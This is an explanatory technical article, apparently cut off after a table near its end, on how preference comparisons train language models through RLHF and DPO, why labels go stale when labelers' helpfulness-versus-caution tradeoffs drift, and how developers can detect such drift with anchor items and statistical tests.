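# Preference data that goes stale when labelers' criteria change

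## How human comparisons teach a model its tradeoffs

Preference data consist of comparisons, each recording which of two AI model outputs a person, called a labeler, judged better. Developers use these comparisons to train models toward qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness, and to set how much of one quality a model should give up for another. Labelers may change their criteria while a developer is still collecting data, and earlier comparisons then reflect tradeoffs that the labelers no longer want.

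Comparisons became the usual form of feedback because they are easy to give. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. They also compare answers more consistently than they score them. However, a comparison shows which answer the labeler preferred but little about how strongly they preferred it.

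### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns comparisons into behavior. InstructGPT, which OpenAI built on its language model GPT-3, is a well-documented case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors as labelers and went through these steps:

1. Labelers wrote model answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
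2. The team sampled several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and labelers ranked them. A ranking is a bundle of comparisons.
3. From the rankings the team trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, a prediction of how well labelers would like that output.
4. The policy, meaning the model in training seen as a rule for producing outputs, answered about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise its scores.

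No labeler takes part in step 4, so the policy learns about people's wishes there only through the reward model and picks up that model's mistakes too. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues noted that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers.

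Step 3 needs a rule that links scores to choices. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the odds of a win. Developers fit the reward model by looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimizing the sum of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would not change the sum.

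A policy trained only to maximize its score tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language models trained this way often produce nonsense. The usual objective in step 4 therefore subtracts a penalty from the score. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. A larger β keeps the policy closer to that point.

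Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best policy under the penalized objective has a known form for any given reward. Solving that form for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to the output. The prompt term cancels when one output's reward is subtracted from another's, so they could put the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the policy directly. Each update raises the probability of the winning output and lowers that of the loser, and the update is largest when the policy's implied ranking is most wrong. Because DPO uses the same comparisons and the same formula as RLHF with a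 reward model, a change in what labelers reward affects both in the same way.

### Human labels in 2026

By 2026, people supply only part of the feedback. In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert describes feedback from AI models as the default. Cost is an obvious reason. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs between $1 and $10 or more, and one from an AI model less than a cent. Practitioners' rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but systematically biased. Some later studies get the best results by sending the hard items to people and most of the rest to AI. The leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, according to Lambert, though the exact mix of human and AI feedback behind the latest models is unknown.

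Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combines human labels with written rules. It has published a constitution describing the values it wants Claude to have, and InfoQ (2026) reports that the company uses it in training to generate synthetic data, including rankings of responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes later-stage training aimed at the constitution's values, and also mentions paid workers who help through "preference selection". The mix has changed quickly. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that chat-based RLHF data made up the vast majority of the company's alignment training at the time of Claude 4. Anthropic has since added documents about the constitution, answers with explicit ethical reasoning, and a wider range of training environments.

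### Criteria and exchange rates

Labelers seldom reward one thing only. Ouyang and colleagues wanted their model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these can pull apart. A simple way to picture the conflict is to write the reward as a weighted sum of qualities:

r = w₁ × (quality 1) + w₂ × (quality 2) + …

A labeler's criteria are the qualities in the weighted sum and the weight on each. The sum is a simplification, because real reward models are neural networks that aren't given a list of qualities. Researchers often use it in theoretical work, where they treat the reward as a weighted sum of numerical features of the output.

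Suppose a user asks an assistant what to take for a headache, and suppose that helpfulness and caution are the only qualities that count. Three possible outputs have these invented scores:

| Output | Helpfulness | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| A: names a painkiller and a dose | 3 | 1 |
| B: suggests asking a pharmacist | 1 | 2 |
| C: names a painkiller and a dose, and lists who should avoid it | 3 | 2 |

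Two outputs form a tradeoff pair when each is better than the other on at least one quality. For example, if output A is two points more helpful and output B is one point more cautious, the choice between them depends on how much weight labelers give each quality. If both weights are 1, A leads by 2 − 1 = 1 point and labelers choose it 73% of the time. If the weight on caution rises to 3, A trails by 1 point and labelers choose it only 27% of the time.

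The ratio of the two weights is the exchange rate, which is how much of one quality labelers will give up for one unit of another. In the first case they would give up one point of helpfulness for one point of caution, and in the second case they would give up three. Their preference between A and B switches at an exchange rate of 2, where the two are equally attractive.

A and C are a dominance pair. C is as helpful as A and more cautious, so it scores higher as long as caution has some positive weight. A labeler who picks C shows that they value caution, but reveals almost nothing about how much helpfulness they would give up for it. Only tradeoff pairs provide much information about that, and they are also the pairs whose outcome can flip when the weights change.

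### The assumption of fixed weights

Neither the Bradley–Terry formula nor the DPO objective includes the time at which a label was collected. Rafailov and colleagues assume a "static dataset" of comparisons, all drawn from one distribution of preferences. In terms of the weighted sum, this stationarity assumption means that one fixed set of weights produced every label, from the first day of collection to the last.

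Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, single it out as a key assumption of current methods and doubt that it holds for data gathered over long periods. New information can change what people want, and so can social influence. A method that ignores the change gives old labels the same importance as new ones and handles the disagreement between them as noise. (Their own alternative starts from a Bradley–Terry model whose reward depends on time.)

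In the headache example, suppose labelers compare A with B 1,000 times when their weight on caution is 1, and another 1,000 times after it has risen to 3. A wins about 730 of the early comparisons and 270 of the later ones, or half of the total. A reward model fitted to all 2,000 would score A and B as equal, which implies an exchange rate of 2. No labeler held that rate in either period, and more data in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

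### Four changes that are easy to confuse

New labels can disagree with old ones for four reasons, and the remedies differ. One reason is that labelers now want something different.

When labelers' criteria change, the same people weigh the same two outputs differently, perhaps because they have read about a painkiller's side effects. Such a change over time is called drift, whether it is gradual or sudden, and the moment of a sudden change is a change point. A comparison is stale if its outcome would probably be different under present criteria, or would have different odds. Rankings by an AI model can also go stale. When a company revises the document that its AI judge follows, the older rankings still reflect the older text.

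Training changes the policy, so older comparisons eventually concern outputs it no longer produces. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots using human comparisons of short video clips. They normally collected comparisons throughout training. In one test they collected them only at the start, when the policy producing the clips had barely learned anything, and the results were poor. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

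In the Pong test, a computer labeled the clips using the true game score, so the criteria stayed the same and the result is not a case of drift. The range of situations the policy got into changed, and the early clips had taught the reward model only part of what mattered there. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue alongside training.

Language model developers adopted the practice of collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. Ouyang and colleagues describe a loop in which labelers compare outputs of the current best policy and the team then trains a new reward model, although most of their comparisons came from earlier, supervised policies. Meta gathered the preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Casper and colleagues explain that relabeling too often wastes information in the existing labels, while waiting too long lets the policy shift to outputs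 where the reward model is unreliable. Fresh labels cover those new outputs, but the old labels may still be good judgments of the outputs they describe.

**The pool of labelers changes.** Suppose half the labelers give caution a weight of 1 and the other half give it a weight of 3. If a data vendor replaces most of the second group with people like the first, A starts to win more often, even though no individual labeler's criteria have changed. The makeup of the pool depends partly on who happens to be hired. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI reported that roughly half of its labelers were Filipino or Bangladeshi and roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old. Across three projects they cite, labelers agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time, so a new team could easily shift the average.

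There is some evidence on the other side. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers. This is reassuring about overall quality but is weak evidence about tradeoffs. InstructGPT followed instructions better, made up fewer facts and, when asked to be respectful, wrote less toxic text, so people who weigh these qualities quite differently could all prefer it.

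**The same labeler answers inconsistently.** People get tired or hurry, and those paid per item have a reason to take less care. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a labeler answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. Close choices add to the inconsistency even when labelers are attentive. With both weights at 1, a labeler picks A over B 73% of the time. If repeated answers are independent, a labeler who judges that pair twice will contradict the first answer in about 39% of cases, even with the same criteria. One reversal is therefore weak evidence that the labeler's criteria have changed. It is more useful to compare reversals with the labeler's ordinary rate of self-contradiction, which a developer can estimate by asking the same question twice within a short time (a test-retest check).

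## Working out what earlier comparisons still say about a later tradeoff

Suppose labelers' criteria have changed, and a developer wants to know how much helpfulness the policy should now give up for caution. Old comparisons can fail to answer this in two ways. They may be biased because they reflect a tradeoff labelers no longer accept, in which case a model fitted to them gives a precise but outdated answer. Or they may lack the necessary information because the outputs being compared never differed in caution. Giving old labels less weight can reduce the bias, but it can't supply the missing information.

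### Bias: old labels outvote new ones

In one version of the headache example, labelers first give helpfulness a weight of 1 and caution a weight of 0.5. They later raise caution's weight to 2 and leave helpfulness at 1, so their exchange rate rises from 0.5 to 2.

Output A is one point more helpful than output B and one point less cautious, a difference of (+1, −1). Under the early weights, A leads by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points and wins 62% of the time. Under the later weights, it trails by 1 point and wins 27% of the time.

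Suppose the developer has 900 old labels and 100 new ones for pairs like this, and fits one reward model to all of them. A's expected share of wins is 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.59. The fitted model therefore scores A above B, and the policy learns to produce outputs like A, although present labelers choose B almost three times in four. The model would score B higher only if new labels made up more than about 35% of the pool, which would take about 480 new labels alongside the 900 old ones. The developer could get the same result with only 100 new labels by counting each old label as less than about 0.21 of a new one.

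In a simulation by Son and colleagues, old labels outweighed new ones in this way. A second reward model, which disagreed with the first on most pairs, took over the labeling late in the data set. Standard DPO learned the first model's preferences because they made up most of the data.

Close to the switching point, the pooled labels look like indifference, as in the earlier example with 1,000 labels from each period. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that a data set built from opposed preferences can have exactly the same distribution as one from people who don't care either way. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point does not correct a stale reward.

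Dominance pairs, where one response is better on both qualities, are different because the old labels still favor the right response. If A is one point better on both, it wins 82% of the time under the early weights and 95% under the later ones. The old labels understate how strongly present labelers prefer A, and so does the pooled estimate of 83%, but training on those labels still moves the policy in the right direction.

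### Missing information: labels that never tested caution

Statisticians use the Fisher information matrix to work out how precisely a data set can pin down the weights. For a weighted-sum reward and the Bradley–Terry formula, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give it as

I = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The sum runs over all comparisons. The vector d lists the differences between the two outputs, one entry per quality, and p is the probability that the first output wins. The outer product d dᵀ is a square table of the products of every pair of entries in d. With enough data, the inverse of I gives the variances of the estimated weights, so more information means smaller errors.

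The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the odds are even and shrinks toward zero as they become lopsided. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) derives the same effect for a reward model that learns from one comparison at a time. As the gap in reward grows, the comparison stops changing the model.

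The outer product determines which weights a comparison is informative about. Suppose that in all 900 old comparisons the outputs differed by one point in helpfulness and not at all in caution, so that d = (1, 0). Each comparison then contributes 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.197, and only to the helpfulness entry:

| | Helpfulness | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| **Helpfulness** | 177 | 0 |
| **Caution** | 0 | 0 |

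These labels fit any weight on caution equally well. With ten times as many comparisons of the same kind, the 177 would rise to 1,770 and the zeros would stay at zero.

The gap is harder to spot if every pair has the difference (1, −1). No entry of the matrix is zero, but the labels depend only on the difference between the two weights. Weights of 1 and 0.5 would produce the same labels as weights of 10 and 9.5, although the exchange rates are 0.5 and 0.95. The developer needs pairs with at least one other difference, such as (1, 1), to tell these weights apart. Son and colleagues rule out such gaps in their theoretical guarantee by assuming that the starting model's outputs vary in every direction of the feature space.

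Good coverage does not remove bias. Suppose half of the 900 old pairs have the difference (1, −1) and half have (1, 1). The standard error of the caution weight, computed from the matrix, is then about 0.08, so the developer would estimate 0.5 with some confidence. But the present weight is 2, about 19 standard errors away. The matrix does not show this bias because its formula assumes a single set of weights.

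This false confidence can also misdirect later data collection. Shen and colleagues describe a method for choosing which pairs to label next that includes the information from past data. After a change in criteria, the method would treat a question as settled because the old labels answered it well. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes the same weakness in systems that learn which response each user will like. These systems keep a related matrix that can only accumulate confidence, so they can't distinguish outdated confidence from valid confidence. In a simulated change of users' preferences, prediction errors were largest for the users who cared most about helpfulness, factuality and fluency. Before the change, the model had learned these three qualities well. The errors remained largest for these users through further training.

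Missing information has several causes, some of which arise before labeling. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) finds that the prompt restricts which qualities the outputs can achieve. A question about the capital of France, for example, leaves little room for caution. Labelers may also overlook a difference between outputs. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which is about teaching robots, gives each quality in each question an attention factor. If the factor is zero, the person chooses as if the quality did not exist. Old outputs could therefore vary widely in caution even though their labels contain no information about it.

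Developers may even have a reason to remove tradeoff pairs. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on equal-sized data sets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted, meaning that each output was better on one of two qualities. Models trained with fewer conflicts generally did better on both qualities, but they covered a narrower range of tradeoffs when the researchers varied the weights on those qualities. A developer who filters out conflicting pairs to get a cleaner training signal may therefore discard most of the evidence about the exchange rate between the qualities.

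### How far an old verdict reaches

One old comparison can establish only a limited amount about a labeler's present weights. The weights can be drawn as one arrow, and the difference between two outputs as another, pointing from B to A. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) uses the fact that a labeler who never makes mistakes prefers A exactly when the two arrows are no more than 90° apart. An old choice of A therefore rules out half of all possible directions for the weights at the time of that choice.

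If the weights have since turned by an angle θ, the two angles add up at worst:

angle(difference, present weights) ≤ angle(difference, old weights) + θ ≤ 90° + θ

At θ = 90° the limit is 180°, which every direction satisfies, so the old choice gives no information about the present weights. Son and colleagues' synthetic test used a 90° turn, moving the weights from one half of the features to the other.

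The turn from (1, 0.5) to (1, 2) is about 37°. An old choice of A therefore places the present weights within 127° of the difference, which rules out about 30% of directions, down from 50%. The loss is greater with more qualities. With ten, a 37° turn leaves the old choice ruling out less than 3% of directions, because nearly all directions in a ten-dimensional space are close to perpendicular to any given direction.

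The developer rarely knows θ. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that moral preference data often come from a single session. The developer can't tell from one session how far anyone's weights have turned.

The limit covers the worst case, in which the developer knows nothing about where the old weights pointed. A developer who has estimated the old weights can calculate a margin for each old verdict, equal to 90° minus the angle between the difference and those weights. The difference (+1, −1) lies 72° from the old weights, so a turn of more than 18° in the wrong direction reverses the verdict. The difference (+1, +1) lies 18° from them, so its margin is 72°.

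### Which comparisons expire first

With two qualities there is a simpler rule. If A offers *a* more points of helpfulness and *b* fewer points of caution, the verdict flips when the exchange rate passes *a*/*b*. A change from 0.5 to 2 reverses the pairs whose ratio lies between those two numbers and no others:

| Difference (helpfulness, caution) | A wins, early weights | A wins, later weights | Old verdict |
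|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1) | 62% | 27% | reversed |
| (+3, −1) | 92% | 73% | A still wins |
| (+1, −3) | 38% | 1% | B still wins |
| (+1, +1) | 82% | 95% | A still wins |
| (+1, 0) | 73% | 73% | A still wins, at the same odds |

The first comparisons to become outdated are those in which the outputs differ a lot but labelers were nearly split, because the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Tradeoff pairs in which one output gained a great deal for a small sacrifice stay valid longer, and dominance pairs stay valid longest. No change in the exchange rate can reverse a dominance pair while both weights stay positive, so a reversal would mean that labelers had begun to penalize one of the qualities, for example because they found cautious answers preachy.

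A comparison can split labelers almost evenly and still be far from expiry. This happens when two outputs differ by (+0.1, +0.1), where the verdict has the same 72° margin as the larger dominance pair. A developer therefore needs some estimate of the difference in each quality as well as the overall win rate.

Dropping the expired tradeoff pairs loses information about the exchange rate. That rate changes only when the weight vector changes direction, and under the early weights, one (+1, −1) comparison provides about 14 times as much information about such a change as one (+1, +1) comparison.

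### Why high accuracy can hide the problem

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the labelers' choice higher. Suppose 85% of the pairs in a test set have difference (+1, +1) and 15% have difference (+1, −1). A reward model with the old weights picks A every time. It matches the old labels 79% of the time, the best any model could do on them, and this number stays the same however much the criteria change.

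Collecting fresh labels for the same pairs may not reveal the problem. The outdated model scores 85% on them, higher than before, because present labelers choose A more consistently in the dominance pairs, but its accuracy on the tradeoff pairs has fallen from 62% to 27%. A model with the present weights would score 92% overall, but a developer without such a model has no benchmark for the 85%. It is better to report accuracy on tradeoff pairs separately.

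A share of 15% is realistic for some data. Li and colleagues counted how often two or more qualities favored different outputs. In HelpSteer, a data set that rates responses on qualities such as correctness and verbosity, this happened in 12% of pairs when they considered three qualities and 18% when they considered five. In BeaverTails, which contains safety-related questions, helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in 54% of pairs. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) also found large differences between tasks when it compared pairs of reward models trained for different objectives. On dialogue, the two models systematically disagreed about which response was better, while on summaries they agreed about as often as chance would predict. Old held-out accuracy is therefore a worse guide for a data set like HelpSteer than for one like BeaverTails.

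Research on drifting classifiers, which sort cases by the sign of a weighted sum, helps explain the difference. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) measures drift as the probability that the old rule and the new one disagree on a random case. If the cases spread evenly in all directions, this probability is θ/180°, or about 20% for the 37° turn. *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) relies on the same ratio for normally distributed data. But real comparisons aren't spread evenly. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) notes that without such an assumption, the weights can move a long way while the distribution of labeled data barely changes. If 99% of pairs are dominance pairs, labelers could reverse their exchange rate and alter only 1% of verdicts.

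Later training makes the hidden error more important. Once a policy has learned to avoid outputs that are worse in every respect, most of the choices left to it are tradeoffs, where the outdated weights do the most damage. Experiments on reward models in general point the same way, although none of them involved a change in criteria:

- *Helping or Herding?* (2023) trained 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar data. They diverged on unfamiliar data, and their disagreement tended to grow as a policy trained against one of them.
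- *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy.
- *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a benchmark can mislead when the policy's own outputs differ substantially from the benchmark's.

### Where the weighted sum breaks down

All of these calculations assume that labelers add up qualities with fixed weights, and there is some evidence that they roughly do. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), people compared speech samples on five dimensions and also chose an overall winner. A score that weighted the five equally predicted the overall winner with 93.0% accuracy on English–Japanese comparisons, and a more flexible model did no better, at 92.1%. On English–Spanish comparisons, where labelers agreed less with one another, the equal-weight score reached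 82.6%. These accuracy figures have the weakness just described. When the five judgments all favor the same sample, almost any set of positive weights would predict the winner, so the result is better evidence that the dimensions cover what people care about than that their weights are equal.

People may also judge by something that a sum of rewards leaves out. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) considers clips such as one of a car speeding toward a wall it hasn't hit yet and another of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because the crash would come after it ends. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behavior falls short of the best available. In a simple grid world, regret predicted human choices better than summed reward did. They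 also proved that if people do choose by summed reward, even unlimited comparisons can fail to identify a reward that leads to the same best behavior as the true one.

This objection is less serious for the comparisons discussed here. The two theories give the same predictions when both clips start from the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance. Two finished answers to one prompt come close to meeting those conditions, but a labeler who judges fragments of an AI agent's long task is more like someone watching the car.

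Limited attention is a more serious problem for the argument because its effects can look like a change in weights. Suppose labelers have always given caution a weight of 2 but notice only a quarter of any difference in it. They will choose as if the weight were 0.5. If a new interface then highlights safety problems, the win rate of A over B falls from 62% to 27%, as in the example, although nobody's values have changed. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that comparisons alone, however many there are, generally cannot separate what people value from what they notice. A win rate near 50% may mean that the two options are close in value, or that there is a large difference between them that is hard to see.

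Uneven attention can also produce data that no single set of scores fits. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B and B is better than C, and most labelers get each pair right. But the difference between B and C is much easier to notice than the others, so B beats C by a wide margin while A beats each of them by a narrow one. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks B above A. The fitted scores depend on which pairs the developer sampled as well as on what people prefer, so a new mix of pairs could shift the apparent exchange rate even if preferences stayed the same. Xing found the expected inconsistency in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and it was larger than sampling noise could explain.

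Finally, labelers may redefine the qualities themselves, in which case even dominance pairs can mislead. In the headache example, output C is as helpful as output A and one point more cautious, because it lists who should avoid the painkiller. With weights of 1 on helpfulness and 0.5 on caution, labelers choose C 62% of the time. If they come to see such lists as padding and take a point off C's helpfulness, they choose C only 38% of the time, even though the weights haven't changed. A developer using the old quality scores would think the outputs still differed only in caution, and would conclude that the weight on caution had become negative. Asking labelers to score helpfulness and caution separately on the same outputs would reveal the mistake, because C's helpfulness score would have dropped.

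## Measuring whether labelers' criteria have changed

If output A's win rate falls, labelers' criteria may have changed, but the cause could also be new hires, a new interface or careless labeling. To tell these apart, a developer has to show the same comparisons to the same people again and keep enough records to interpret their answers.

### Records and anchor items

Each comparison needs a date, a code for the labeler, the version of the instructions and interface, and the position of each output on the screen. Few data sets include all this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the data available to researchers typically contain the prompt, the responses and the label, but not how long the labeler had been working, when they took breaks or what they had read before. These details are easy to record at the time, and nobody can reconstruct them later.

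The developer also needs anchor items, each a stored prompt with two stored outputs that labelers judge again at intervals. Only the labels on an anchor can change, whereas ordinary new comparisons also differ from old ones in their outputs because the policy keeps changing.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, monitored an AI judge by having it repeatedly rescore a fixed set of items, called anchors, that people had already labeled. Changes in the product under evaluation couldn't affect the anchors, so a shift in their scores had to come from the judge. When Li replaced the judge with a different model version, the method correctly attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs. People are harder to monitor because they may remember an anchor, so a developer should hide anchors among new items and vary which output appears on the left.

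The most useful anchors are tradeoff pairs in which the preferred output switches at different exchange rates. Suppose five anchors switch at rates of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Labelers with an exchange rate of 0.7 will tend to choose the more helpful output in the pairs that switch at 1 or above, and the more cautious output in the other two. If their rate rises to 1.5, their choice should change only in the pair that switches at 1. It also helps to add a few dominance pairs, because a labeler who starts getting them wrong may be rushing.

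Both returning labelers and new hires should judge the anchors. If returning labelers answer differently from before, their own behavior has changed. If new hires differ from returning labelers on the same day, the pool has changed.

### Separating noise from change

Some repeats should fall within a single session and others in different sessions. Criteria have little time to change within a session, so contradictions there mostly reflect noise, while contradictions between sessions reflect both noise and drift.

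Let p₁ and p₂ be a labeler's probability of choosing A before and after a change. If the answers are independent, then

contradictions between sessions = average contradictions within sessions + (p₁ − p₂)²

When A's win rate falls from 62% to 27%, as in the headache example, labelers contradict themselves in 47% of repeats within an early session and 39% within a later one, an average of 43%. When the first judgment is made in an early session and the repeat in a later one, they contradict themselves in 56% of repeats. That rate exceeds the average by about 0.125, which is the square of the fall in A's win rate (about 0.354).

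Small changes are hard to see because contradictions rise with the square of the change in A's win rate. If the win rate fell by 10 percentage points, contradictions would rise by only one point. The developer will also overestimate drift if labelers recall their answers from ten minutes ago and repeat them, because the within-session rate will then understate the noise.

Labelers' judgments vary considerably even when their criteria haven't changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people judged 75 pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases, with 74% agreement when they had originally called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. No one repeated a judgment within the same session, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement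 was noise. The study then tested its models only on the "much better" judgments, which were more consistent. That gives cleaner data but removes many of the close calls, where a change in criteria would show up first.

Test-retest reliability is the agreement between a person's earlier and later answers, and a low value isn't always a fault. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes labelers who classified techniques of social influence and relabeled some items after a long stretch of work. Their self-agreement averaged 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with experts at 0.51 and non-experts at 0.39. According to the paper, perfect self-agreement would have ruled out any gain in competence.

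### Testing the direction of flips

The direction of the flips is more informative than their number. Suppose labelers judge 400 tradeoff pairs in January and again in June, and 88 verdicts flip. Of these, 60 move toward the more cautious output and 28 toward the more helpful one. If nothing but noise were at work, flips in the two directions would be equally likely, so the developer would expect about 44 of each. McNemar's test measures the imbalance:

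(60 − 28)² / (60 + 28) = 1,024 / 88 ≈ 11.6

Without a real change, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and would reach 11.6 less than once in 1,000 tries. The more cautious output gained 32 verdicts out of 400, or 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 12.5. A developer who tracked only the flip rate would probably have missed this, because by the formula above, a uniform shift of 8 points raises that rate by less than one point.

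The developer must choose the repeated pairs without looking at the earlier answers. Suppose A wins 62% of the time, and the developer repeats only the comparisons that A won. On the second try, 38% will flip to B even if the labelers' criteria haven't changed, and none can flip from B to A.

The test also needs enough flips. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two labelers each judged 80 items a second time without being told they were repeats. One kept 61 labels and the other kept 67. On the repeats, the first labeler added the label "annoying" three times and removed it four times, a nearly even split. The second added it twice and never removed it. An exact version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.5 for that result, the lowest value two flips can produce. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six flips, all in one direction.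 The second labeler also used "annoying" more often in a second batch, labeled on a different day. For one group of papers, the rate rose from 5.6% to 10.0%. But there were too few hidden repeats to show whether the labeler's standards had changed.

McNemar's test treats the 400 repeats as independent, but one labeler who changed a lot could account for most of the 60 flips. To account for this, the developer can toss a coin for each labeler and, on heads, reverse the direction of all that labeler's flips. After thousands of rounds of this, the p-value is the share of rounds with an imbalance at least as large as the observed 32, in either direction.

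Testing too often causes false alarms. Li reran an ordinary significance test after every new observation and got a false alarm in 75% of data streams that contained no change. Developers should set the test dates in advance or use a method designed for continuous monitoring.

If the 88 flips had split 44 to 44, the statistic would be zero. The simplest explanation for an even split is noise, but opposite changes in different labelers could also produce one. Suppose half the labelers go from choosing A 62% of the time to 27%, while the other half go from 27% to 62%. A's overall win rate stays at 45% and the flips balance, although everyone's criteria have changed. The change is still visible in the flip rate, because labelers contradict themselves in 56% of repeats between sessions but only 43% within a session. A policy trained on the average preference would need no correction, but a model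 personalized to each labeler would be wrong for all of them.

### Comparing the weights

To find out which criteria changed, the developer scores the outputs on each quality, fits the weights separately for each period, and compares the rates at which labelers trade one quality for another. Both periods should have the same mix of pairs, because the mix also affects the fitted rates.

The raw weights are a poor guide because they also depend on how consistently people choose. If labelers become careless, weights of 1 and 0.5 might shrink to 0.5 and 0.25. The exchange rate is still 0.5, yet A's win rate in a (+1, −1) pair falls from 62% to 56%, which could unbalance the flips and look like a move toward caution. Comparing several kinds of pairs exposes the difference:

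| Difference (helpfulness, caution) | A wins, early weights | A wins, careless labelers | A wins, exchange rate of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1) | 62% | 56% | 27% |
| (+1, −3) | 38% | 44% | 1% |

Carelessness moves both win rates toward 50%, so one falls and the other rises. A higher weight on caution lowers both.

Detecting a large change doesn't take much data. Suppose each period has 200 comparisons, half with the difference (1, −1) and half with (1, 1). By the information formula in the previous section, the standard error of the exchange rate is about 0.17 when the weights are 1 and 0.5, and about 0.41 when they are 1 and 2. The rise from 0.5 to 2 is more than three times the standard error of the difference. But the developer would need about 2,300 comparisons in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.7.

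### Shifting weights in judgments about kidney patients

*Moral Change or Noise?* used repeated items and refitted weights to study moral judgments. Participants saw pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and chose who should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents and years of life to be gained. Each session had 60 comparisons, and sessions were about 45 hours apart. Of the 1,410 participants, the analysis covers 404 who gave valid responses in three to five sessions. They were probably more careful than the rest, since they kept coming back and passed the attention checks.

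Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the patients shuffled. They differed in how many tradeoffs they involved:

- In two pairs, seven facts favored one patient and one fact favored the other.
- In two pairs, each patient had the advantage on two facts and the other four were equal.
- In two pairs, each patient had the advantage on four facts.

On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and were most consistent on the pairs with the fewest tradeoffs. Two answers from the same participant to the same pair would differ more often than that. For example, someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will contradict themselves in 32% of repeats.

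Participants were also less consistent when their other answers implied that the two patients were close in priority. The researchers took this and similar patterns as evidence that the instability was more than random noise. But the Bradley–Terry formula predicts more flips in close pairs even if the weights never change, so this pattern is also consistent with random noise.

The team also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and measured how often models from different sessions predicted the same choice. Agreement declined as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Splitting the participants at the median on both measures gave four groups:

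| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important fact |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, after starting with more facts |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many facts, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many facts and changed their weights considerably |

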